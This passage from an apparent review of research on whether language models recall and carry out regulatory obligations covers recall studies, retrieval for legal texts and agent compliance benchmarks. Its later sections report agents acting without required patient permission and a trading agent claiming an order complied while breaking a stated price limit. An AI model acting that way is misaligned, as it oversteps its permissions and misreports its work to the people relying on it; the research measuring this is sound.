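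To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two with the bassist as the answer and two, in reverse, with the band as the answer. They counted a fact as known only if the model got most attempts right on each question. The table gives percentages of all facts, except in the last column, which divides the facts recalled directly by the facts stored.

| Model | Not stored | Stored, never recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled directly | Direct recall of stored facts |
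|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 74% |

Google's Gemma 3 family is the cleanest comparison because one developer made all four sizes. As model size increased, the share of facts the model had not stored fell from 85% to 23%, and direct recall of stored facts rose from 6% to 47%. Larger models in this family therefore stored more facts and were better at recalling them. The researchers conclude that scaling increases what a model stores but does not necessarily improve what it can access. The share of facts stored but never recalled did rise from 13% to 32%, but a model that stores more facts also has more facts it can fail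 to recall.

The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, so storage was no longer their main problem. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26–34% of all facts despite having stored them. With reasoning, that share fell to 11–12%.

Rarity affected recall more than storage in these models. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, but it directly recalled 85% of the stored popular facts and only 63% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning helped more with the rare facts, adding 20 points compared with 11 for the popular ones. It worked less well in the Gemma models, which have no built-in reasoning mode. Asking them to think step by step made them more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts but less consistent.

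Models also had more trouble with reverse questions. GPT-5 directly recalled 83% of its stored facts when the question ran in the same direction as the text, and 74% when it ran in reverse. Reverse questions were no harder when the model was given multiple-choice options. The same reversal can occur when users ask for advice, because a regulation may name the duty first and the trigger afterwards, while a user describes the trigger and needs to know the duty. Nobody has tested whether this causes omissions, but it is one way a model could pass an exam on a rule and still leave it out of its advice.

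Models probably store a smaller share of regulatory detail than of these facts, because developers tend to favor Wikipedia in training data and every question in the study has a single short answer. The 95–98% is therefore better read as an upper limit for regulatory detail than as an estimate.

### Questions with more than one answer

Small failures of recall add up when an answer must include every item on a list. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 87.7% of the Wikipedia facts. If it recalled each of ten obligations with that probability, independently of the others, it would name all ten about 27% of the time (0.877¹⁰).

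Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, measured completeness directly, though with shorter lists. They searched web pages that standard quality filters discard, looking for facts on which sources disagree. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. An AI agent and human reviewers checked that independent public sources supported each version. This produced 1,094 questions, such as "What birth date was reported for Mother Teresa?", which don't reveal that there is more than one answer. A response counts as complete if it gives every verified answer, partial if it gives only some, and failed if it gives none or includes a wrong one. All the models answered closed-book.

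| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed | Complete, as a share of complete and partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 46.3% | 41.5% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.5% | 55.5% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28.2% | 57.2% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% | 35.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% | 53.7% |

The six models below 10 billion parameters gave complete answers 5.5% of the time on average. Kimi K3, which has more than a trillion parameters, scored highest of the 32 models, at 52.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached about 50%.

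As Qwen3.5 models got larger, failures became rare, but partial answers more than tripled. The smallest model was usually no help, while the largest usually gave a correct but incomplete answer. Larger models can therefore omit less overall and still give more answers whose only fault is an omission.

Pan and colleagues counted the web pages supporting each version in their own collection, since developers don't publish their training data. Models gave more partial answers and failed less when more pages supported the common version, and gave more complete answers when more pages supported the less common one. The same may be true of a general rule and its exception. If so, more text about the 30-day appeal period would help a model answer "30 days", but only text about federal agencies would help it add the 60-day exception.

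Averaged over the models, 38.7% of answers about people, organizations and events were complete, compared with 12.0% of those about government and civic affairs, the category closest to regulation. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete answers by 14 points but slightly lowered the rates of the two smallest Qwen models.

The comparison with obligations is imperfect. Mother Teresa was born only once, so a model that gives one date may have judged the other to be a mistake. A drug maker has to meet all of its obligations, so a model might list them more completely than it lists conflicting dates. But an inventory of obligations may contain a dozen items, while many of these questions have two answers, and a longer list could make omissions more likely.

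### Does this carry over to regulation?

The argument that larger models omit fewer obligations depends on several claims. Researchers have tested some of them and have to assume the rest.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models recall more rarely mentioned facts | Measured | Scholarly references and facts about people, places and institutions |
| Larger models give more complete answers when there are several | Measured | Questions on which web pages disagree |
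| Obligations and their exceptions behave like these facts | Assumed | Smith and colleagues list procedural knowledge among the kinds they did not test |
| Training text rarely states the exceptions that models miss | Assumed | No published count of such mentions appears to exist |
| A model that can recall a duty will raise it in its advice | Assumed | Customer-service agents left out rules that were in their own instructions |

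The few tests that compare model sizes on regulation give mixed evidence that larger models do better. *OmniCompliance-100K* is the largest, with about 106,000 cases under 74 laws and policies. A model reads the background of a case and decides whether the behavior was permitted or prohibited. The score is the average of the F1 scores for the two answers. Qwen2.5 scored 57.1 with 1.5 billion parameters, 88.6 with 3 billion and 84.9 with 7 billion. Llama scored 67.9 with 3 billion and 76.0 with 8 billion. Grok 4.1, a leading commercial model at the time, scored 85.6, 3 points below the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

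Larger size therefore helped only up to a point, unlike on rare facts, where the gains were steady. This is probably because a case description can give away the verdict. The one about the Dutch bank ING describes responses that took up to 90 days, "exceeding standard time limits". A model can mark this as prohibited without knowing what the limit is or that one exists. Some small models also leaned toward answering "prohibited". Llama's 3-billion-parameter version scored 29 points higher on prohibited cases than on permitted ones under the US health privacy law HIPAA. Because the test allows only two answers, it can't detect an omitted duty.

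*EADC* is closer to the question, because a model has to point out the compliance problem in a request that doesn't mention it. Among models with the same architecture, larger ones did better, and no open model did better than human legal experts. This is the best evidence that size helps models raise problems unprompted, although stating a risk is easier than listing the duties that follow from it.

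Knowledge of statutes seems to depend heavily on training data as well as model size. *CLaw* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asked ten general-purpose models to identify the article of a Chinese law that contains a given provision. The best, Doubao 1.5 Pro, was right 58.8% of the time. The four models from Chinese developers took the top four places, ahead of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Paragraph-level accuracy was about a third as high on average. Xu and colleagues infer that size alone is not enough and that repetition in training may be crucial. The inference is reasonable but loose, since several of the developers don't disclose their models' sizes. The models are also from 2024 and 2025.

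More recent models still struggle with the details of national law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models closed-book and found multiple-choice accuracy between 0.577 and 0.905. When the models wrote their own answers, none scored above 0.45 for correctness against an expert's reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models that did better on multiple choice also tended to write better answers (a rank correlation of 0.94). Only about half of the legal provisions that models cited were correct.

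Earlier results in regulated fields are also mixed. Larger models recalled more from the FDA drug labels, but one small model beat GPT-4o on the data protection assessments, and another matched GPT-4.1 on the open-ended fire-safety questions. Reasoning modes brought no significant gain on those fire-safety questions. These comparisons all involve models from different developers, so none isolates the effect of size.

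Much of the difference between small and large models is in what they remember, so giving them the relevant text should narrow the gap. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports this for general questions, where a passage containing the answer helped smaller models more than larger ones.

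## Does access to the source texts stop omissions?

In tests on regulation, retrieval usually raises the share of obligations that appear in models' answers, with the biggest gains for weaker models and unfamiliar rules. It doesn't stop omissions, because an obligation can be lost at any step between the rulebook and the answer.

### How an obligation drops out

A company that builds an assistant for small drug makers has to decide in advance which documents the assistant will search. If it loads the federal regulations but not FDA's 2011 guidance, then when a user asks for a master production record, the assistant can find 211.100 but not the document explaining that this section requires validation. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024), which draws on case studies, lists missing content first among its seven failure points.

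A program then splits the documents into passages, which can separate a duty from its exception or from a table it refers to. Zolfaghari, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Think Inside the Chunk*, studied this problem in a UN regulation on automatic emergency braking in cars. The regulation's paragraphs refer to other paragraphs, which refer to tables, so a passage on its own may lack the speeds at which a manufacturer has to test the car. Their system follows these references in advance and adds the referenced text to the passage.

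Language models then had to write the test scenarios that the regulation requires. The retrieval system scored 82.99 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy with consistency across types of scenario. A setup without retrieval came second with 57.94, ahead of four other retrieval systems. Zolfaghari and colleagues were testing their own system, and they ran each configuration only once.

The search step ranks passages against the user's question. It may count shared keywords or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Neither method can determine which version of a rule is in force. Chakraborty and Guha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph RAG*, give the example of a construction contract that called for Grade 25 concrete in 2020. An amendment changed this to Grade 30, and a later addendum changed it to Grade 40. All three passages match a question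 about the concrete grade, but only the last is valid. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that legal retrieval has to recover both the structure of the law and its state on a given date, and that researchers have not yet settled on a tested way to do this.

The system passes only the highest-ranked passages to the model, typically five to ten, so the model doesn't see any duty that appears only in lower-ranked ones. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that longer lists of passages contained the right one more often, but that answers were best with a moderate number and got worse beyond it. The model may also leave out a duty that is stated in the passages it receives.

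### A search starts from the user's question

Even if every step worked well, the search would still favor text about what the user asked for. A request for a master production record matches the rules on what such a record must contain, but it has little in common with the duty to validate the process, so the passage on validation will rank low. Retrieval is therefore best suited to direct questions and least suited to cases where nobody asks about obligations, as seems to have happened with Purolea's owner.

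Users also leave out facts that trigger obligations, such as a plan to sell the product, so nothing prompts a search for the rules on selling. Lou and Shin cite a test in which models silently assumed values for missing facts and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. A system that assumes a wrong value before searching will look up the rules for the wrong situation.

One remedy is to add the likely duties to the search query. Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan (2026) tried this in *CA-RAG* with data-sharing agreements in education, finance and healthcare. Their system writes the agreement section by section, adding required items to each section's search from a prepared outline of such agreements and a map of what the policies require. For a section on transfers to third parties, an ordinary search returned general passages on data sharing, while the expanded query also included transfer mechanisms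 and data protection impact assessments.

With six passages per section, the share of relevant passages found rose modestly, from 0.540 to 0.595. The true shares are probably lower, because the researchers counted only relevant passages that either search had ranked in its top 20. In finance, the expanded search found less direct support for the mandatory clauses than the ordinary search did.

Kumar and colleagues also kept the search unchanged and gave the model the required items only when it wrote the text. The agreements covered more of the clauses but scored lower on overall compliance. Either way, someone had to list the requirements beforehand, which a first-time drug maker can't do.

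### Financial rules with and without the rulebook

A tester can measure what retrieval adds by asking the same questions with and without the rulebook. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with ObliQA, the questions about Abu Dhabi's financial rules, using small models that a bank could run on its own computers. The table gives the results for entailment, contradiction and obligation coverage, which the RePASs metric combines.

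| Model | Setting | Entailment | Contradiction | Obligation coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Closed-book | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Retrieval | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| Teuken-7B | Closed-book | 0.836 | 0.096 | 0.247 | 0.662 |
| Teuken-7B | Retrieval | 0.944 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.673 |

Retrieval raised each model's combined score by only 0.011. Yet when Deußer and colleagues read the answers written without retrieval, they found plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing.

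Such vague answers scored well because they make few specific claims and so contradict little. For Qwen, retrieval raised coverage by 0.132 but also raised contradiction by 0.108, which cancels most of the gain. Deußer and colleagues conclude that only obligation coverage clearly separates the two settings. That is true for Qwen, but Teuken's entailment rose by more than its coverage did.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The closed-book runs covered 132 questions for Qwen and 89 for Teuken, compared with 150 for the runs with retrieval. The metric also counted only obligations in the retrieved passages, which the closed-book models never saw, so those models got no credit for stating a correct obligation from elsewhere in the rulebook.

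Retrieval nearly doubled Qwen's coverage, but only to 30%, even though the prompt instructed the model to include every obligation in the passages it received. Some of the missing 70% may be obligations that the answers stated in words the metric didn't recognize, as happened in the ObliQA competition. Even so, much of the shortfall arose after the search had found the relevant passages.

Changes to the answering step affected coverage considerably. Showing the models three short worked examples cut Teuken's coverage from 0.332 to 0.259, apparently because it copied their brevity. Training Qwen on fewer than 200 examples of exhaustive answers raised its coverage from 0.301 to 0.409. The training was specific to these rulebooks, though, and lowered Qwen's coverage on questions about Australian case law from 0.377 to 0.238. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, covered 0.877 of the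 obligations without any extra training, but much of what it wrote had no support in any single passage (entailment 0.693).

The search was good by the standards of the field. After the researchers trained it on the rulebooks, it placed 77% of the relevant passages in its top ten, compared with 26% for the original legal language model and 68% for a plain keyword search. A filter then discarded passages scoring below 0.7 out of 1. The researchers explain that a weakly relevant passage adds obligations that the metric expects the answer to cover. By the same logic, omitting a real duty that the filter removed can't lower the answer's score.

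### Unemployment insurance law in 50 states

Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance under a common federal framework. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months on each edition of a 200-page set of tables comparing the state laws. Hariri and Ho (2025) turned these tables into a benchmark, LaborBench, in *AI for Statutory Simplification*. One question is whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from the federal unemployment tax law.

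Models answered yes or no to whether a provision exists, either from memory or with up to five sections of state statutes and regulations. Recall is the share of provisions in the official tables for which the model answered "yes", so low recall means many omissions. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that were right.

| Model | Recall, closed-book | Recall, retrieval | Precision, closed-book | Precision, retrieval |
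|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.673 | 0.854 | 0.461 | 0.547 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.114 | 0.616 | 0.419 | 0.654 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.758 | 0.889 | 0.450 | 0.555 |

Retrieval reduced omissions for all three models, especially Gemini, which had answered "no" to almost everything without it. Average F1 rose from 0.481 to 0.665, although the second average includes two more models. Even with the legal text, the models were wrong in 35–45% of the cases where they answered "yes". These models are now old, but their errors are still informative.

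Hariri and Ho checked 30 answers by hand. The search had found the right section 93% of the time, but accuracy in those cases was 77%. Most of the errors in this small sample therefore came from misreading the right section.

In another run, the models had to cite the passage they relied on or report that none was relevant. They reported no relevant passage almost a fifth of the time, and recall in those cases was 0.12. The prompt had encouraged them to answer "no" if nothing seemed relevant. That is dangerous in a compliance assistant, because it can tell users that no duty exists when it has only failed to find one.

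Retrieval tended to help less in more populous states (a correlation of −0.40 between population and gain). F1 rose by 0.05 for California and by 0.30 for Idaho. Models may have already learned more about the law of large states because people write more about it. That would fit the results on rare facts, but Hariri and Ho didn't test it.

### Commercial survey tools and gaps in the official tables

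In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) ran 1,647 LaborBench questions through three systems made for comparing state laws. Two are commercial tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, and the third is STARA, a research system that some of the researchers had helped build.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system in the original study | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
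| Lexis+ AI | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Westlaw AI | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| STARA | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| STARA, after corrections to the official tables | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Lexis+ AI, a commercial tool, missed 71% of the provisions in the official tables. When the researchers asked it about three states at a time instead of all 50, 12 of its 24 answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

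Westlaw AI missed few provisions but reported 596 that the tables didn't contain. Many of these were on a related topic. For example, it treated laws on deducting child support from benefits as authority to recover food stamp debts. It also limits queries to 300 characters, which left little room to define the question.

Afane and colleagues write that Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI both did worse than a system that always answers yes, but they give conflicting F1 scores for that baseline (73% in the text and 0.67 in the table). Their published error counts imply that only about 40% of the correct answers are yes, which would give the baseline an F1 of about 0.57. Westlaw AI would then beat the baseline, but Lexis+ AI would not.

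STARA attaches definitions, cross-references and parent sections to each provision, narrows the code with a keyword filter, and has a model judge every provision that remains, instead of ranking passages and keeping the top few. This turns the search into a series of small judgments, which models handled better than listing in the word-list experiments. But it is slow, taking about 3.3 hours to answer one question for all 50 states if it runs one task at a time.

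The researchers then checked STARA's 181 apparent false alarms against the statutes. In 135 of them, the provision was real and the Department of Labor's tables had omitted it. Most of the rest were reasoning errors, such as counting an expired rule still printed in the code. The tables omitted self-employment assistance programs or the laws authorizing them in five states. They listed financial hardship as California's only ground for waiving repayment of excess benefits, although the statute also allows a waiver on grounds of fairness or when the employer induced the overpayment. They also lacked nine Michigan provisions, which affected about 29% of the questions on that state.

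The lawyers had months to work, but their tables still had gaps that came to light only because STARA's results differed from them. The corrected score of 92% doesn't account for provisions that both STARA and the tables missed, because the researchers didn't recheck those. They also corrected the tables only where STARA's results differed. In a sample of three question types, 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 apparent false alarms and 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 turned out to be correct, so the commercial tools' scores would probably rise a little too with the same kind of correction.

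STARA missed 69 provisions, 24 of them on just two topics, part-time work searches and the coverage of nonprofit organizations. Its keyword filter discarded some provisions because the states phrased them unusually. It missed the rule on part-time work in Utah, Oregon and Nevada because it searched only statutes, and those states put the rule in regulations or policy documents.

### A student thesis on security standards

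The value of retrieval may depend on what the model already knows. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Mariyanayagam (2026) tested this with 93 security risks from a compliance software company. An expert at the company matched each risk to one control in ISO/IEC 27002, an established international standard, and one clause in the guidance that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published in June 2025. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 had to name the same control and clause. With retrieval, they chose from five candidates.

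| Model | ISO, closed-book | ISO, retrieval | ENISA, closed-book | ENISA, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.0% | 79.6% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.0% | 84.9% | 0% | 35.5% |

On the ISO standard, retrieval cut the gap between the models from 43 to 5.3 percentage points. GPT-5.1 improved a great deal, while Claude, which already knew the standard well, didn't improve at all. On the new guidance, neither model could name a single correct clause without retrieval. That result may understate what the models knew, because a model could know a duty without knowing its clause number.

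The five retrieved candidates included the right ENISA clause for only 63.4% of the risks, so the models could not answer correctly for the rest. When the clause was included, they picked it slightly more than half the time.

The thesis also has the models judge whether a company's existing measures cover the clause, which is close to detecting an omission. Retrieval raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.9%, but this metric counts answers one step off on a three-step scale as correct, so a model that always answered "partially covered" would score 100%. Exact-match accuracy rose from 59.1% to 65.6%, and GPT-5.1 with retrieval never labeled a risk "covered", although a third of the risks were.

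This student thesis uses 93 cases and a single run, though a second expert confirmed nearly all the automatic gradings in a sample. Each risk has only one correct clause per document, so the results can't show whether a model would list several duties that apply together.

### When retrieval is worth having

These studies give good reason to use retrieval where the model doesn't know the rules, as with new guidance, the rules of small states, and small models. Retrieval also gives users such as compliance officers the legal text to check an answer against, which a closed-book answer doesn't provide even when it is right. Deußer and colleagues consider this the main benefit of retrieval in their tests.

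Retrieval helps less as models learn more, and Claude's results on the ISO standard suggest that it can provide no gain for a famous rule. It might even make a strong model do worse if the prompt confines the model to the retrieved passages, because the model then can't mention a duty that it remembers but the search missed. A sensible prompt would let the model add such duties and mark them as unsupported by the retrieved text, but none of these studies tested such a prompt.

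Putting the whole rulebook in the prompt avoids having to search it for the right passages, but the length can cause problems. Models did much worse with a full drug label than with only the relevant passages, and a rulebook can be far longer than a label. For building codes, models scored nearly perfectly when given the right table as plain sentences, but an expert had picked the table.

### Agents that search repeatedly

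Most of the systems above search once. The survey *SoK* (2026) distinguishes this one-shot retrieval from iterative retrieval, in which the system uses what it has found to choose its next search, and self-refining retrieval, in which it also criticizes and revises its results. An agent that can search again might notice that a rule has an exception and search for it.

The clearest comparison of one-shot and repeated search uses history questions, in *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026). On 18 of 120 questions, the agent found the right document only in a later search, and on those it did much better than one-shot retrieval. On other questions it drifted off the point. One agent, asked for the final actual total of a sum of money, searched for the total amount allocated and found a separate transfer. Overall, repeated search had no uniform advantage.

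Searching again helps only with certain failures. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026), it raised accuracy by 8.6% or 25.3%, depending on the method, when the first search had missed the needed passage. Accuracy hardly changed (−0.5%) when the first search had found the passage but the passage didn't state the needed fact. An agent looking for the duty to validate a drug-making process could fail in the second way, because it may find 211.100(a) and see nothing in it about validation.

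Rewording a query often isn't enough either. *Hierarchical Abstract Tree for Cross-Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that when the first reworded query failed, later ones usually failed too, because they kept the same focus. An agent writing a production record might search for "batch record" and then "manufacturing instructions" without finding the validation requirements.

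The agent also has to decide when to stop searching. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that search tools rarely report what share of the relevant material they returned, so an agent can't tell how much it has missed.

Following citations is more promising, because the agent can use the regulation's own references to decide where to look. Chakraborty and Guha built an agent that does this and tested it on 20 questions about the Code of Federal Regulations. It answered 19 correctly and completely, compared with 5 for an ordinary embedding search. But the test is very small, and the one question they print names the section it is about. They also measure accuracy as the share of an answer's keywords that appear in the source, so an answer could leave out half the rule and still get full marks. Citations also lead only to duties that the text mentions, and a rule on production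 records might not mention validation.

No published test appears to both let agents search a body of regulation repeatedly and score their answers against an inventory of obligations. Most of the agents in LexAgentHallu could look up statutes, but the benchmark didn't compare one search with several.

Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, come closest to testing whether an agent looks up a fact that nobody mentioned. They gave agents tools for looking up an investor's profile and holdings, and asked how much the investor would receive from selling shares in an Indian mutual fund. In one case the investor lived abroad, so the law required tax withholding, and the right answer was 536,350 rupees. An agent that didn't check where the investor lived would answer 552,835. In one run, the agent never used the tool that would have shown where the investor lived.

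When Yadav and colleagues changed the tools or the prompt to demand the deciding fact, the agents fetched it but didn't always use it in the calculation. The newest models fetched it without being told to. The researchers used only two cases and chose the two main models because those models had failed in earlier trials, so the study shows how such omissions happen but doesn't estimate how often they happen.

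## Do models carry out the obligations they can state?

In the mutual fund test, agents sometimes looked up where the investor lived and then left that fact out of the calculation. A model can likewise state an obligation and fail to carry it out. This failure won't show up in a written answer, so researchers give an agent a case to handle and read the record of its actions.

### How a test reads an action record

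Suppose a customer tells a bank's agent that a cash machine paid out $60 but took $100 from their account. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments, a bank that requires written confirmation of an oral complaint must say so when the customer complains and give the address to send it to. One agent gives this notice and files the dispute, and another only files the dispute. The bank's database looks the same either way, so a test that checks only the final result would pass both agents.

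The record shows the difference because it lists every message and tool call in order. If the agent asks the customer to approve the filing at event 15, it passes if the notice is event 12 and fails if the notice is event 18 or never appears. ContractEval checks the order of steps in much the same way. A deadline test compares clock times instead of event numbers.

*AgentLTL* (2026) expresses such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "A must happen before B". A program can then score the record without a model judge, and for some rules it can block a forbidden action before the agent takes it. *MANTRA* (2026) turns manuals written for people into similar constraints. According to *MANTRA*, model judges are easier to set up but unreliable on strict time rules, preconditions and forbidden actions in long records. But a program can't easily determine whether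 a loosely worded message amounts to the required notice, so some tests use both programs and model judges.

### Customer service under US regulation

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods in *CXBENCH*. They extracted 55 obligations from US regulatory material and merged them into 53 rule cards. Each card gives the source, when the duty applies, what the agent must do, and what in the record would show that it did so. The 120 tasks cover six fields, with a language model playing the customer. A program checks the order of steps, the agent's permissions, and whether the submitted details match those the customer confirmed. A model judge uses a checklist to assess what the agent said, such as whether it gave a disclosure or promised an outcome it couldn't guarantee.

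Seven models attempted each task once, for 840 runs. They reached the right outcome in 582 runs (69.3%), but they did so while following the required process in only 116 (13.8% of all runs). The table gives the counts for each field, out of 140 runs.

| Field | Right outcome | Right outcome and process | Share of right outcomes with the right process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 132 | 8 | 6% |
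| Government benefits | 118 | 6 | 5% |
| Healthcare | 19 | 3 | 16% |
| Insurance | 113 | 25 | 22% |
| Telecommunications | 94 | 37 | 39% |
| Utilities | 106 | 37 | 35% |

The judge alone rejected 329 of the 466 runs that reached the right outcome by the wrong process, the program alone rejected 38, and both rejected 99. Most failures therefore involved requirements on the judge's checklists, but Yu and colleagues break down failures by rule only for the program's checks, so we can't tell which disclosures agents skipped most.

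The paper singles out an insurance rule that required the agent to read the policy summary before checking whether the person reporting a claim had the authority to do so. The agent broke this rule in 47 of the 466 runs. The rule comes from an insurer's workflow, not from the regulations, so breaking it isn't necessarily illegal. In one insurance run, GPT-5.4 mini correctly filed a request to review a total loss but never checked the caller's authority. It also gave the required notices for a first draft without clearly carrying them over to the corrected draft.

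The scoring is strict, because one failed item of any severity fails the whole process. The judge doesn't seem too harsh. Of 120 runs, it marked the process correct in 33 and one expert marked it correct in 27, and they agreed on 106. This is only modest evidence, because the researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge. The people who reviewed the rule cards for applicability were software engineers, not lawyers.

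### What a skipped step doesn't prove

The agents in CXBench received policy instructions, but not the full criteria used to grade them. An agent that skipped a notice could therefore have been unaware of the requirement, failed to recall it, or thought it didn't apply.

A skipped step can also result from a missing fact. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes agents that break a company's policy because they cannot see the deciding facts when they act. For example, an agent may know that a file must stay inside the company but be unable to see that the recipient works elsewhere. Its record would look the same as that of an agent that did not know the rule.

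An agent may even break a rule it has just followed correctly. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that decide which items in a queue to release. After an agent had correctly released one item, it was more likely to wrongly release a similar one that the rule covered. Writing each item's status wherever the item appeared removed at least 87% of this effect in every model tested. In the models where the researchers compared the two methods, this worked better than restating the rule. The agents evidently had the rule but failed to apply it to the item they were deciding on.

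The best evidence comes from patient advocacy. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulates 47 cases based on real ones. In one, an agent must get a patient a new walker by finding out which plan pays, obtaining a prescription and ordering from a supplier. The agent needs the patient's permission before it shares records, and some cases include deadlines on a simulated clock. A program checks permission and evidence each time the agent acts.

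In BABA-Bench, fourteen models reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs. They broke the procedure in 254 (28%) of those 921 runs, including 164 in which they acted without a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 reached every required outcome in 81.6% of its runs, but did so without breaking the procedure in only 52.5%. In CXBench, a far higher share of successful runs, 80%, broke the procedure. The difference is partly because BABA-Bench's score leaves out 134 conduct rules that require a judgment about the conversation, the kind of requirement that CXBench's judge assessed.

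When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case, the share of fully correct runs rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. Part of the gain comes from agents reaching the outcome at all, since the route also includes whom to contact. Still, the result suggests that agents fail more often at working out which steps a case needs than at performing them.

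### Citing a rule while breaking it

In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded what a trading agent said about the rules separately from the order it placed. The agent starts with $100,000 and makes three decisions a day for ten days. Its prompt gives the rules of a simplified market, and a program rejects any order that breaks them.

In one session based on China's stock market, the price had risen from the previous day's close of $102.30 to $118.10. The rules forbade trades more than 10% from that close, which put the upper limit at $112.53. The agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote that the 15.4% rise was far beyond the 10% band. It then tried to sell 900 shares at $118.10 and said that the order complied with all the rules, but the program rejected it.

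The same order broke a second rule, against selling shares on the day of purchase, because the agent had bought 100 of the 900 that day. The prompt hadn't shown when the agent bought them, which may explain this breach, but ignorance can't explain the first.

The table shows how often the program rejected orders from newer models. Rule breaches are a subset of the rejected orders, and the rest failed for reasons such as lack of cash.

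| Model | Orders rejected | Rule breaches | Sessions with no orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 8.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 11.5% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 11.8% | 17.2% |

Astra looks the most compliant partly because it often placed no orders, and a session without orders counts as zero rejections. Among sessions with at least one order, Astra's rejection rate is about 15% (8.9 / 0.575) and Claude Fable's is about 13% (11.5 / 0.893).

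The agents also broke more rules when their prompt described them as aggressive investors. Astra's rejection rate was 14.6% with an aggressive persona and 3.2% with a conservative one, and Kimi's rates were 28.8% and 9.0%. Both groups had the same written rules, but they faced different price movements, so the persona may not account for the whole difference.

A second test, ReguBench, uses models as market monitors. Each prompt describes a pattern of manipulation, such as spoofing, where a trader places large orders and cancels them. The model must decide whether one marked trade, shown with up to eight neighboring trades, belongs to that pattern. The four models had F1 scores between 60.6% and 70.9% on 900 trades. A simple statistical classifier, trained on 900 other labeled trades, reached 89.2% with the same information.

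The models scored 8 to 18 points higher when account names hinted at each trader's role, so they were relying partly on the names instead of applying the description to the trades. Some of their errors occur because the label for one pattern depends on a time boundary that the monitor isn't given.

Luo and colleagues also had the models audit 256 orders from earlier sessions, half of which the program had rejected. Given the rules, the account and the order, Claude Fable approved 8 of the 128 rejected orders. When it also saw the trader's explanation, it approved 19. Adding an instruction to explicitly check the order cut this to 2. The other three models showed no clear effects. All of the models' mistaken approvals concerned limits on holdings, cash or borrowing, where the auditor had to do some bookkeeping. None involved the price band or same-day sales.

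### Scores on financial conduct rules

In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) measure compliance with any rulebook a user supplies. They tested their method on 11 documents, including three on financial conduct: guidance from FINRA (which oversees US brokers), the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, and two articles of the EU's MiFID II directive. They use a model to extract the obligations, then test a system on each one in four situations: a direct request, a scenario, a borderline case, and a request that pushes it to break the rule. A model judge scores each response 0 for compliant, 0.5 for marginal, or 1 for a violation.

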